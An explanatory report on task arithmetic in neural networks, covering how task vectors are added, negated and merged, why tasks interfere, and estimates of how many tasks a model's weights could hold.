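# How many tasks can be stored and combined by adding and subtracting model weights

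## What does it mean to add, subtract and merge tasks in a model's weights?

Task arithmetic changes what a neural network can do by adding numbers to its weights or subtracting numbers from them, without training it again. The weights are the adjustable numbers by which each layer of the network multiplies its input. A large language model has billions of them. Developers first pretrain the network, adjusting its weights step by step on a very large, general collection of text or images. They often then fine-tune it by continuing to adjust the weights on a smaller collection chosen for one purpose, such as reading traffic signs. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little.

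The pretrained model is the base model, and a copy of it fine-tuned on one task is an expert. Both have the same number of weights in the same layout, so anyone who holds the two can subtract one from the other, weight by weight. The result is the task vector, a list of numbers as long as the model itself. If a weight stood at 0.50 in the base model and at 0.53 in the expert, the task vector has +0.03 in that place. With θ₀ for the base model's weights and θᵢ for those of the expert on task i, the definition is

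τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

People can save a task vector as a file, scale it, add it to the base model, or sum it with the vectors of other tasks. This report covers how many task vectors can be added to one model before they interfere with one another, and whether more can be added to a larger model.

### The three operations

Addition puts a task vector back on the base model, multiplied by a number λ, the scaling coefficient: θ₀ + λτ. At λ = 1 this returns the expert exactly, and at λ = 0.5 it gives a model halfway between base and expert. Negation subtracts the vector instead, θ₀ − λτ, and so moves the weights in the direction opposite to the one in which fine-tuning moved them, in the hope of weakening or removing a behaviour. Merging combines several experts into one set of weights, and in its simplest form it adds the sum of their task vectors:

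merged weights = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

Suppose a toy model has three weights, 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10. Task A's vector is (+0.03, 0, −0.02) and task B's is (−0.01, +0.04, −0.02). With λ = 1, the merged weights are 0.52, −0.16 and 0.06. With λ = ½, they are 0.51, −0.18 and 0.08, the average of the two experts' weights. For n experts, setting λ to 1/n averages their weights, while setting it to 1 adds all their changes in full.

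The choice of λ, the number that multiplies the summed task changes, matters a lot. Averaging eight experts shrinks each task's change to an eighth of its size, which may be too small to be effective. Summing keeps each change at full size but also adds the other seven at full size. Practitioners therefore use examples held back from training to find a value in between. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, tried every λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. On eight image tasks, the best summed model classified 70.8% of images correctly, against 66.5% for the plain average. On twenty tasks, the average did slightly better, at 61.1% against 60.6%. Averaging twenty experts is equivalent to λ = 0.05, which they did not include in their search.

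Each task can have its own coefficient, λ, as in the general formula that Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*. They explain that most methods use a single shared λ because a full search is impractical. Eleven candidate values for each of eight tasks make more than 200 million combinations to test.

All of this assumes that the experts started from the same base model. The hidden units of a network (the intermediate values that each layer computes) have no fixed order, so shuffling them and rearranging their connections to match doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks trained separately therefore tend to put similar features in different places, and adding their weights mixes unrelated quantities. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the shared starting point the most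 important single condition for merging, since fine-tuning leaves each unit in roughly the role that pretraining gave it. According to the survey, the main attraction of merging is that a merged model takes no more computation to run than one expert, whereas an ensemble runs every expert and pools the answers.

### Where the idea came from

Averaging weights is older than task arithmetic. Song and Zheng trace it to work from 2018, when researchers found that paths of low error connect separately trained networks, and that averaging successive snapshots from one training run gives a model that performs better on new data. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, posted by Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues in December 2022, went further by treating the change in weights from fine-tuning as something that can itself be added or subtracted. Its results are now dated, but nearly all later work starts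 from its set-up.

Most of their image experiments used CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. Adding the vectors of two image tasks gave a single model that kept, on average, about 99% of the two experts' accuracy. Adding the vectors of all eight tasks lowered accuracy further. To test negation on language, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of outputs that a classifier marked as toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model's general ability to predict text barely declined. They also found that when four tasks form an analogy ("A is to B as C is to D"), combining the vectors of three could improve performance on the fourth without any data from it.

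In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) repeated the eight-task experiments with the same recipe. They used CLIP image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers that describes it, in several sizes, including the small ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14. Adding all eight vectors raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4% on the small encoder and from 64.4% to 85.1% on the larger one. For negation, they subtracted one task at a time, as strongly as they could while the model kept 95% of its accuracy on ImageNet, a general set of photographs used as the control. Average accuracy on the subtracted task fell from 48.4% to 24.0% on the small encoder and from 64.4% to 18.0% on the larger one, while accuracy on the control fell by about three points in both cases.

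The same authors defined task arithmetic as perfect when adding a task's vector changes the model's output only on that task's inputs, however many other vectors are present. Real models only partly meet this definition.

Negation has since been used for machine unlearning, which tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review of unlearning for language models, places negation among the methods intended to remove knowledge from the weights rather than only suppress it in the output. The review also cites a growing body of work questioning whether removal methods in general actually remove the knowledge.

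### Rank, singular values and LoRA

Most of a network's weights are stored in matrices, although we have so far treated a task vector as a flat list. Fine-tuning changes each matrix by adding another matrix of the same shape. The rank of this added matrix is the number of independent directions it uses, and several estimates of capacity depend on it.

In the matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2), the lower row is half the upper one, so the matrix holds only one pattern and its rank is 1. Given an input (x, y), it computes x + 2y and outputs that value twice, doubled the first time. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) treats x and y separately, and its rank is 2.

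Any matrix splits into a sum of such one-pattern pieces, each at right angles to the others, and the singular values are the strengths of the pieces. They are 5 and 0 for the first matrix and 3 and 1 for the second. Rank counts every piece whose strength is above zero. Stable rank gives weaker pieces less weight. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the second matrix that is (9 + 1)/9, or about 1.1, because the stronger piece contributes 9 of the 10 in the sum of squares.

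LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that builds in this restriction. The trainer freezes the original matrix and learns two thin matrices, whose product is the update. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a chosen rank of 16, that means learning about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The resulting update, called a LoRA adapter, is a task vector that can use at most 16 directions in that matrix. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such cap, but its updates also tend to be low-rank. In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) argues that task vectors behave approximately like gradients, the directions in which training pushes the weights. Task vectors inherit the low-rank structure that gradients tend to have.

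### The usual test

Most measurements of merging on images use one family of tasks. The original eight tasks are to classify car models, textures, satellite images of land, traffic signs, handwritten digits, aerial scenes, everyday scenes and house numbers. Wang and colleagues extended the set to 14 by adding flowers, pets, tissue samples, facial expressions and two sets of small photographs, one with a hundred categories and one with ten. Their set of 20 adds handwritten letters, another ten-category photograph set, food, clothing, Japanese characters and film reviews shown as images of text. Each task has a public expert, so different groups can merge the same files and compare results.

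The test is easier than it looks because each task has its own head, the last step of a classifier, which turns the encoder's description of an image into a choice among labels. In *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026), the text half of CLIP encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a" followed by each class name, and the model picks the class whose encoding is closest to the image's. Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Not To Interfere*, follow the usual practice of merging only the image encoders and keeping a fixed head for each task.

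When the merged model classifies an image of a traffic sign, it chooses only among traffic-sign labels and cannot answer "lake" or "pizza". The tester has therefore partly identified the task for the model. A stricter test would pool the labels from all the tasks, several hundred even for the original eight, and accuracy would probably be lower. Merged language models get no such help from separate heads because all their tasks share one output vocabulary, but the wording of a prompt often shows which task it is.

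### How much of the gain survives

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a merge has worked, because the base model can already do part of each task. Many papers report normalized accuracy, which is the merged model's accuracy divided by the expert's, averaged over tasks. Wang and colleagues report a normalized accuracy of 76.5% for the eight-task sum on the small encoder. But the base model's accuracy on these tasks is 48.4% and the experts' is 92.8%, so the base model would have a normalized accuracy of roughly 50% without any merging.

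The share of gain retained corrects for that:

share of gain retained = (merged accuracy − base accuracy) / (expert accuracy − base accuracy)

For the same merge, the share of the experts' gain over the base model that survives is (70.8 − 48.4)/(92.8 − 48.4), or about 50%. A share of 0% means that the merged model is no better than the base model on average, and a negative share means that it is worse. Computing the share from averages over all tasks is safer than computing it task by task, because if an expert beats the base model by only one point and the merged model falls one point below the base, the share for that task is −100%.

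Merging loses accuracy as people add tasks, but newer methods can do better than the plain sum. On 20 tasks and the larger encoder, Ramesh and colleagues report 74.0% for the plain sum and 91.3% for their best method, which adjusts each expert on unlabelled images before merging. The separate experts average 94.7%. Wang and colleagues measured 65.1% for the base model, so the plain sum retains about 30% of the experts' gain over the base model and the newer method about 89%. A limit measured with one merging method therefore can't be assumed to apply to others.

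### Three things called capacity

Statements about how many tasks the weights can hold often disagree because their authors are counting different things.

Storage capacity is the number of tasks that can be recovered from the summed weights when extra information is available for each task, such as a task mask, which uses one yes-or-no bit per weight to select which parts of the summed vector to use. Single-model capacity is the number of tasks that one fixed set of merged weights can perform, with no masks or weights kept per task. Diminishing returns concern how much each further expert adds to what the merged model could already do.

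Wang and colleagues show that storage capacity can be much larger than single-model capacity. They summed the eight task vectors for the small encoder and built a mask for each task. With each task's mask applied, accuracy averaged 92.6%, almost the experts' 92.8%. The fixed merged model, made from the same sum without masks, reached 70.8%. The sum had therefore kept the information for the eight tasks, but recovering it took a different mask for each task, so the 92.6% doesn't prove that one model can do all eight.

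Each mask also takes up one bit per weight, compared with 32 bits for an ordinary stored weight, so masks for a hundred tasks would take up as much space as about three whole models. If a "key" contained the entire task vector, storage capacity would be unlimited and therefore meaningless. Any report of storage capacity should include the size of this extra information.

The capacity of a single model can mean how many tasks fit in the weights that a sum of task vectors can reach, or how many fit in any weights the network could have. A sum of nine task vectors, whatever their coefficients, stays within a nine-dimensional slice of a space with many millions of dimensions. Yang and colleagues tested whether better models lie outside that slice by taking a nine-task merge on the small encoder and training it further on a held-back tenth of the original training data. Average accuracy rose by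 17.7 points, but it did not improve at all when they kept only the part of the weight change that lay inside the slice. Further training on labelled examples is not arithmetic, so this result doesn't show that a sum can do better, but it does mean that a poor sum is weak evidence that the network has run out of capacity. Joint training, in which one model learns from the data of all the tasks together, is the fairer standard for the network's capacity.

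Finally, diminishing returns can appear in a model with plenty of room. If the tenth expert learned mostly the same things as the first nine, it will add little to any merge. Conversely, new tasks can raise the total gain even as they reduce the gain on earlier tasks. Suppose that ten merged tasks each gain 20 points over the base model, and that with twenty tasks each gains only 12. The average gain has dropped by 40%, but the total has risen from 200 points to 240.

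## Why does adding one task's weights disturb another task?

All tasks in a merged model share the same weights, so adding task B's vector also changes how the model processes task A's inputs. Nothing in task B's training discouraged changes that hurt task A. The harm depends on how large B's vector is and how sensitive task A is to changes in that direction.

### The effect on the first task's loss

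Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a task's examples. Let L be task A's loss, and write a and b for the task vectors of A and B. Near the base model, two quantities approximately determine L. The slope g gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and the curvature H gives the rate at which those slopes themselves change. Adding both vectors at full size then gives

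L(θ₀ + a + b) ≈ L(θ₀) + g·a + ½aᵀHa + g·b + ½bᵀHb + aᵀHb

Here g·b multiplies the lists g and b entry by entry and sums the products. The cross term aᵀHb multiplies every entry of a by every entry of b, scales each product by the curvature for that pair of weights, and sums the results.

The first three terms on the right are the loss of task A's expert, and the last three are the interference from B. Because the cross term depends on both vectors, adding b can change the loss on task A by a different amount in A's expert than in the base model.

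If fine-tuning took expert A to the lowest point of its loss, the slope there is zero, so g + Ha = 0. The terms g·b and aᵀHb then cancel, leaving ½bᵀHb. This term is never negative, because no move away from the lowest point can reduce the loss, and doubling b quadruples the term. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026) proves an exact version for any loss smooth enough to have a curvature, replacing H with a weighted average of the curvature along the straight line from expert A to the new weights.

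In practice people usually scale the vectors down. With λ below 1, the merge applies only part of A's own change, and B's vector may supply some of the rest. Compared with adding λa alone, adding λb as well changes task A's loss by

½λ²bᵀHb − λ(1 − λ)aᵀHb

Suppose a and b were identical and both products equalled 1. Adding b would raise task A's loss by 0.5 at λ = 1 but lower it by 0.125 at λ = ½. If b were the opposite of a, adding it at λ = ½ would raise the loss by 0.375. So related tasks can help each other in a scaled-down merge, even though each would disturb the other's finished expert at λ = 1. With more than two tasks, b stands for the sum of all the other vectors. bᵀHb then contains a product for every pair of them, and estimates of capacity depend on how those products add up.

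### A layer with four weights

This is easier to see in a single linear layer, which multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If task B's update to W is Δ, merging it adds Δx to the layer's output for every input, including task A's inputs.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. Its base weights have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it passes its input through unchanged. All of task A's inputs are (1, 0). Task A's update has rows (0, 0) and (0.3, 0), so expert A, the base layer plus this update, outputs (1, 0.3). Task B needs to raise the first output by 0.4 on its own inputs.

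- **Harmless case.** Task B's inputs are all (0, 1), and an update with rows (0, 0.4) and (0, 0) does the job. It adds nothing on task A's input, whose second number is zero. The merged layer still outputs (1, 0.3).
- **Harmful case.** Task B's inputs are all (0.6, 0.8). The smallest update that works has rows (0.24, 0.32) and (0, 0), since 0.24 × 0.6 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 0.4. On task A's input it adds 0.24, so the merged layer outputs (1.24, 0.3).

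Both versions of B's update have the same size, 0.4, but the overlap between the two tasks' inputs differs. The cosine between (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which measures how closely they point the same way, is 0.6, so 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 leaks into task A.

In both cases, A and B change different weights, so their signs cannot conflict and the two updates are at right angles when written as flat lists. Yet only one of the merges is harmless. Keeping tasks on separate weights therefore does not guarantee that they won't interfere with each other. A later section describes an experiment that tests this directly.

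With squared error, the curvature H for one output of such a layer is the table of average products of task A's inputs. Störk showed that the rise in task A's loss is exactly ½bᵀHb. In the harmful case, this is half of 0.24², or 0.0288. The rise is zero only when B's update has no component in any direction that task A's inputs use.

Real updates tend to point in the directions of their own task's inputs, as in the example. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It*, point out that each training step changes a row of a layer's weights by a weighted sum of the layer's inputs at that step. If those inputs stay roughly the same during fine-tuning, the total update is also approximately a weighted sum of them. On the small CLIP encoder, the cosine similarity between a layer's inputs before and after fine-tuning stayed above 0.6 in most layers. The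 argument is therefore useful, though the approximation may be poor in some layers.

Adding one task's weights would not disturb another task if the two used entirely separate features inside the network. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* for small weight changes, where the output responds in proportion to the change. They add that tasks rarely use entirely separate features in practice. When tasks A and B share a feature, training on B changes the weights attached to it, and A's output depends on those weights.

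### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also express their definition of perfect task arithmetic as a formula, under the name weight disentanglement. The output of the model f must split into separate parts:

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = c₀(x) + c₁(x; α₁τ₁) + … + cₙ(x; αₙτₙ)

Each αᵢ is the scaling coefficient for one task. The part cᵢ depends only on task i's vector and is zero for every input outside task i, while c₀ covers the inputs that belong to no task. The definition assumes that no input belongs to two tasks, which is reasonable for traffic signs and handwritten digits but less so for chatbot tasks. It also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model can satisfy it and still perform poorly on every task.

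One experiment measured this interference in pairs of tasks by counting how often adding the second task's vector changed the predicted class on the first task's images, and vice versa. On the small CLIP encoder, these changes were rare close to the base model and became common when the coefficients scaling the vectors exceeded 1. Pretraining was essential for combining tasks. Copies of the same network fine-tuned from random weights averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks, but adding all eight vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%.

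They also tried to improve disentanglement by linearising the model, that is, by replacing the network with its straight-line approximation around the base weights:

f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) gives how strongly each weight affects the output on input x. In this model, adding b shifts the output on x by b·∇f(x; θ₀), whatever other vectors are present. Vectors can therefore no longer combine to produce an effect that none of them has alone.

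Linearising alone does not remove interference, because b can still cause a large shift on task A's inputs. The four-weight layer is already linear, and adding b still does damage in the harmful case. Liu and colleagues show that adding b to a linearised model leaves task A undisturbed only if b·∇f(x; θ₀) is zero across all of A's data. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, write the average squared shift as λ²bᵀGb, where G is a matrix computed from task A's data. This has the same form as the ½bᵀHb above. For each layer, they approximate G from the layer's inputs and from the effect of its outputs on the model's final answer. A shift in an output does no harm if later layers never use that output, as could happen with the first output in our example.

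Linearising helps in practice partly because pretrained CLIP models already separate tasks to some extent. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues examined the functions that a linearised model trained on aerial scenes combines to produce its answers, and found that these functions were much stronger on aerial scenes than on pictures of cars.

Adding the eight vectors gave an average accuracy of 76.5% when the small encoder was fine-tuned in linearised form, against 71.4% with ordinary fine-tuning. The share of the ordinary experts' gain that was retained rose from about 52% to 63%, taking their accuracy of 92.8% as the reference. On the larger encoder, accuracy rose from 85.1% to 88.5%. Subtraction also worked better on the small encoder, reducing accuracy on the task to be forgotten to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% with ordinary fine-tuning, with about the same effect on the control task.

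Linearised models are less accurate on single tasks, where ordinary fine-tuning did best throughout. Dividing each merged model's accuracy by its normalized accuracy gives a rough estimate of the gap. On the small encoder, linearised experts average about 90% and ordinary ones about 93%; on the larger encoder, the figures are about 95% and 96%. The loss can outweigh the benefit. With an encoder pretrained on labelled photographs instead of captions, the linearised merge kept a larger fraction of its experts' accuracy but reached only 41.8%, against 54.9% for the ordinary merge. A linearised model also takes two to three times as much computation to run.

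Ordinary task vectors rely on nonlinear responses of the network that a linear approximation leaves out. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues put these vectors into the linearised small encoder, accuracy after adding all eight fell from 71.4% to 57.1%. The near-linearity of fine-tuning therefore does not alone explain why ordinary task arithmetic works.

### Interaction between tasks in language models

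In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) measured how much combining two task vectors produces effects that neither has alone. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for mathematics, code, general instructions and safe responses, mostly on versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language model. For each pair, they varied the two scaling coefficients independently from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2, giving a 7-by-7 grid of merged models.

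They looked at the model's logits, the raw scores that it gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before converting them to probabilities. If two vectors act independently, their effects on each logit should add:

predicted logit = logit with A alone + logit with B alone − logit of the base model

Suppose the base model gives a token a logit of 1.0, adding the code vector alone raises it to 1.5, and adding the safety vector alone lowers it to 0.8. If these effects add, the merged model's logit will be 1.3. Any difference from 1.3 is interaction between the two vectors.

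They converted the logits to probabilities and compared the distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The interaction ratio is the divergence between the merged model and the additive prediction, divided by the divergence between the merged model and the base model. They averaged each divergence over 60 prompts and the 36 grid points where both coefficients are above zero. They rescaled all the task vectors to the same length so that a pair could not appear more additive just because its vectors were small.

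This covers only part of interference. If B's vector does the same damage to task A's outputs whether or not A's vector is present, the prediction already includes that damage. The harmful case in the four-weight layer would therefore have an interaction ratio of zero.

In the version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, interaction depended on both the pair and the prompt:

| Prompts | Code + math | Code + safety | Difference, in points |
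|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.5% | 8.5% | 6.0 |
| General instructions | 1.7% | 9.3% | 7.6 |
| Mathematics | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.1 |
| Safety | 4.2% | 6.2% | 2.0 |

Both pairs contain the same code adapter, so the other adapter accounts for the difference. It had almost no effect on mathematics prompts, and the uncertainty interval for safety prompts just includes zero. The difference on code prompts also appeared with ordinary fine-tuning of a 0.5-billion-parameter model (4.4 points), in Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 (4.9 points) and in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 (9.5 points). Simple comparisons of the weights or training data did not predict the ratio for pairs Zhu and colleagues held back.

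A high ratio can occur without a conflict between tasks. Random vectors of the same length gave ratios below 0.6%, as expected. But two adapters trained on the same task with different random seeds gave 9.3% on code prompts, higher than the ratio for the code and safety adapters. Adding both adapters moves the model about twice as far in one direction as adding one, and at that distance its response is no longer proportional to the change in its weights.

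### The effect of the prompt format

Zhu and colleagues then tested 60 public programming prompts. Without any template around the prompts, code with safety exceeded code with math by 6.9 points. The difference shrank to 0.3 points when they put the prompts inside the instruction template used to train the adapters. They had predicted that another chat template, which the adapters had never seen in training, would shrink it too, but it grew to 12.5 points.

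They also had the models write programs and tested the programs. They found no clear difference between the pairs, but the estimates were imprecise. On one of the two benchmarks, the interval for the difference ran from −2.4 to 12.6 points, so the effect could be zero or substantial.

The follow-up, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), explains the effect of the template. The adapters change the model's output much more inside the familiar template, so the ratio's denominator, the divergence from the base model, grows about thirteenfold. The interaction itself does not shrink. The fall from 6.9 to 0.3 points therefore reflects the larger divergence and is not evidence that the template stops the adapters from interacting.

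Zhu also tested whether interaction makes merged models fail. Zhu computed the part of the model's activations at a given layer that the two separate adapters do not explain, and subtracted it while the model ran. Subtracting it early in the network achieved nothing, because later layers rebuilt it almost completely, but subtracting it near the end removed 56% of the interaction between code and safety in the output.

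The more important test used a merge that had broken down. With six adapters added at λ = 1.5, the score on coding prompts fell from about 0.9 for a single adapter to 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67 in three training runs. Removing the interaction near the output, at the last token of the prompt, left all three scores unchanged. When Zhu removed it at every position and throughout the generation of the answer, the scores were still only 0.25 to 0.39. Removing only a quarter of it in the same way raised the score in all three runs, by 0.01 to 0.24, for reasons that remain unclear. In a 7-billion-parameter model with three adapters at λ = 2, removing the interaction at a single position recovered at most 4% of the lost score.

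Most of the damage in these merges thus came from the sum of the vectors' separate effects. This matches the harmful case in the four-weight layer, where the combination of updates is perfectly additive and task A's output is still wrong.

For the same reason, the interaction ratio is a poor way to choose a merging method. In the broken six-task merge, a method that trims small changes and settles sign conflicts had the best coding score, 0.84, but also the highest ratio, 0.93. The plain sum scored 0.42 with a ratio of 0.64. When Zhu measured every method against the same additive prediction, the ratios were almost identical. The average distance between the merged model's internal activations and each expert's was a much better guide. It ranked four methods correctly or nearly so in each of the three training runs, and correctly in the 7-billion-parameter model at the one setting that met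 the study's criterion for collapse.

### Consequences for counting tasks

Given these results, it is risky to conclude that a task fits into a merge just because the merged model passes a benchmark written in the training format. A merge of two tasks can look almost perfectly additive in that format but show clear interaction when the same questions are asked plainly. Neither study shows that this interaction makes the model fail more often, but a benchmark that uses only the training format cannot rule that out.

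Larger merges show interaction even inside the training template. At λ = 1 with that template, Zhu found that the ratio rose from 0.003 with two adapters to 0.20 with four and 0.82 with six. The coding score fell by an average of only 0.06, 0.03 and 0.12 in the same merges. Someone counting tasks by the score might conclude that six fit fairly well, although the ratio suggests that the vectors stopped acting independently somewhere between two and six.

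The coding test was also too easy. The base model scored 0.96 on it and the code expert 0.92, so a merged model could lose everything the expert had learned without scoring lower. The eight image tasks avoid this problem because the experts far outperform the base model on them. But they test each expert on images much like those in its training set, so they reveal little about interference on other inputs. A convincing count of tasks needs tests on which the experts clearly beat the base model, with prompts or images in more than one format.

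## How many tasks could the weights hold in principle?

There are at least three ways to estimate how many tasks a set of weights could hold: counting the bits of information the weights can store, counting the separate directions available for task vectors, and measuring the rank that each task's update uses. The results differ enormously and grow at different rates as models get larger. All three methods leave out a great deal, so the numbers below illustrate how a limit could arise but do not predict any particular model's limit.

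### Counting bits

One bit settles one yes-or-no question. Suppose that learning a task means singling out one of 2^I possible behaviours, which takes I bits. T unrelated tasks then have 2^(T × I) possible combinations, and the weights need a different setting for each. If each of d weights can store b bits, only 2^(b × d) settings are available, so

T ≤ bd/I

With b and I fixed, a model with ten times as many weights could hold ten times as many tasks.

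A weight usually takes up 16 or 32 bits of computer memory, but training cannot use all of them. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured b in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small language models on sequences of random tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. They enlarged the training set until the total amount memorised stopped rising. The models stored an average of 3.5 bits per weight in a 16-bit format and 3.8 in a 32-bit format. The figure stayed between 2.9 and 4.2 for models with 80,000 to 6.9 million weights, with no consistent trend, which supports a limit proportional to the number of weights.

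The value of b depends on what the model stores. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) gives about 2 bits per weight for factual knowledge. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each did not lower this figure, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight for small networks that memorised random labels. The amount they stored also grew roughly in proportion to their size.

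Tan, Du and Feng (*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, 2026) applied the random-token test to fine-tuning. In a model with 2.2 million weights, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per weight, while a rank-16 adapter stored 3.4 bits per trained number and a rank-1 adapter stored 2.4. They estimate that a rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion weights could hold at least 80 million bits. If each task needed 80 million bits and the larger model stored 3.5 bits per weight, that model could hold about 300 tasks.

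Most tasks probably need far less. When Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on three-digit addition, it stored only about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples. That figure leaves out whatever the adapter learned about addition in general, so it does not measure I, but it is far below the millions of bits such an adapter could hold.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training rewards the correct ones, provides a more striking example. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 76% to 91% on school mathematics problems by training just 13 numbers, or 208 bits. (Another group measured the model at 88.2% before any such training, so part of the gain may come from answer format.) Supervised training on worked answers reached only 83%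 with the same 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues also found that larger models needed smaller updates to come close to their best performance, so the number of bits needed per task may even fall as models grow.

At 208 bits per task, the limit for 7 billion weights is about 120 million tasks instead of 300. The bit count is therefore too loose to be very useful in practice, unless someone can measure I for the tasks in question. It also leaves out the capacity that pretraining has already used, and it includes every possible setting of the weights, whereas task arithmetic can reach only sums of the task vectors. A task that needs few bits does not necessarily make a small or isolated change, because the 13 numbers control fixed patterns of change across many of the model's matrices. Two such updates could still interfere.

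### Counting directions

A d-dimensional space has room for exactly d directions at right angles to one another. If the angles only have to be close to right angles, the number of directions grows exponentially with d, as *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) explains. Two random lists of 10,000 entries, each entry +1 or −1, typically have a cosine of about 0.01. A standard probability bound shows that one could choose roughly e^(dε²/4) lists of d such entries without any two having a cosine larger than ε. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 70 billion lists.

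A model with billions of weights has room for many nearly orthogonal task vectors, but only a limited number can be added together before it becomes hard to tell which ones are in the sum. Suppose we add M vectors of length 1, each with d entries, and check whether a particular vector is in the sum by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the products. If the vector is there, it contributes 1. Each of the others contributes a small number of random sign, typically about 1/√d in size, and together they add noise of about √(M/d). With d = 10,000, the noise is about 0.1 for a sum of 100 vectors. For a sum of 10,000 vectors it is about 1, as large as the signal, even though a typical pair still has a cosine of only 0.01.

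Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, worked this out for models of memory that store a sequence of symbols as a sum of random vectors. To read an item, one compares the sum with a known list of D candidates and picks the best match. The ratio of signal to noise is √(N/M), where N is the number of dimensions and M the number of items. Their approximation for a small error rate ε gives

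M ≈ N / (4[ln(D − 1) − ln(2ε)])

With 10,000 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the sum can hold about 350 items from an alphabet of 27 symbols, or about 140 from a list of a million. The list can be very long because the number of nearly orthogonal vectors grows exponentially with the dimension, but the number of items that one sum can hold grows only in proportion to the dimension.

*Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* (2026) also reports linear growth in the number of vector pairs that can be stored reliably. The capacity per dimension depends partly on how the stored vectors are read. Frady and colleagues put the maximum at about half a bit per dimension, while the survey cites later methods that recover 1.2 to 1.4 bits.

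For task vectors, however, this theory gives the number that someone could identify in a sum by comparing it with a list of the originals. They could then replace the noisy version of each vector with the clean copy. This is an easier problem than computing with the sum directly, as a merged network does. The network has no list of originals, so it multiplies its input by the noisy sum and passes the result to the next layer.

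Even exact right angles do not make the other vectors small. If 20 task vectors have equal length and are all at right angles, the sum of the 19 that do not belong to task A has 19 times the squared length of A's own vector. Zhou, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *RanDeS*, write out the general formula. For T vectors of equal length with an average cosine of c, the factor is

(T − 1)[1 + (T − 2)c]

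If 20 tasks have updates of equal length with an average cosine of 0.1, the squared length of the sum of the 19 updates other than task A's is about 53 times that of a single update, compared with 19 times if they were at right angles. Right angles therefore slow the growth of this sum, but the harm to task A still depends on how strongly its inputs activate the other updates. We need the rank of those updates to estimate this.

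### Counting rank

Consider a layer with n inputs, and suppose that each task's update has rank r and responds equally strongly to r input directions. Task A's inputs lie within A's own r directions, while the directions of the other tasks are random. On average, a share r/n of the squared length of A's input then falls within task B's directions, so B's update disturbs the output by r/n of the squared size of the change that A's own update makes. If the disturbances from different tasks point in unrelated directions, their squared sizes add up to

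s = (T − 1)r/n

The small CLIP encoder has a width of n = 768. With r = 25 for illustration, the total squared interference s is 0.23 for 8 tasks, 0.62 for 20 tasks, and about 1 for 32 tasks, where the interference is as large as task A's own change. If someone could instead assign each task its own 25 directions, 30 tasks would fit without overlap.

For a given level of interference, the number of tasks is roughly proportional to n/r. A square layer of width n has n² weights, so if r stays the same, the number of tasks grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights. Doubling the width quadruples the weights but only about doubles the number of tasks. If r grew in proportion to the width, larger layers would hold no more tasks than smaller ones. A later section reports the measured rank and overlap of real task vectors.

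Counting bits can give the same square-root growth. A rank-r update to a square layer of width n has about 2nr free numbers. In our example, that is 38,400, compared with 589,824 weights in the layer. If every task filled its update with information, the number of bits per task, I, would grow with the width, and the layer would have room for only about 15 tasks. The limit grows linearly with the number of weights only if a task needs no more bits in a wider model.

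The rank estimate may also be too pessimistic, because it counts every disturbance in the layer's output even if later layers ignore most of it. Suppose that they use only r output directions when processing task A. Only a share r/n of the disturbance then matters, and

s = (T − 1)(r/n)²

In our example, s would reach 1 at about 945 tasks, and the limit would be proportional to the number of weights. Real networks probably fall between these two cases, because later layers are unlikely to be so selective.

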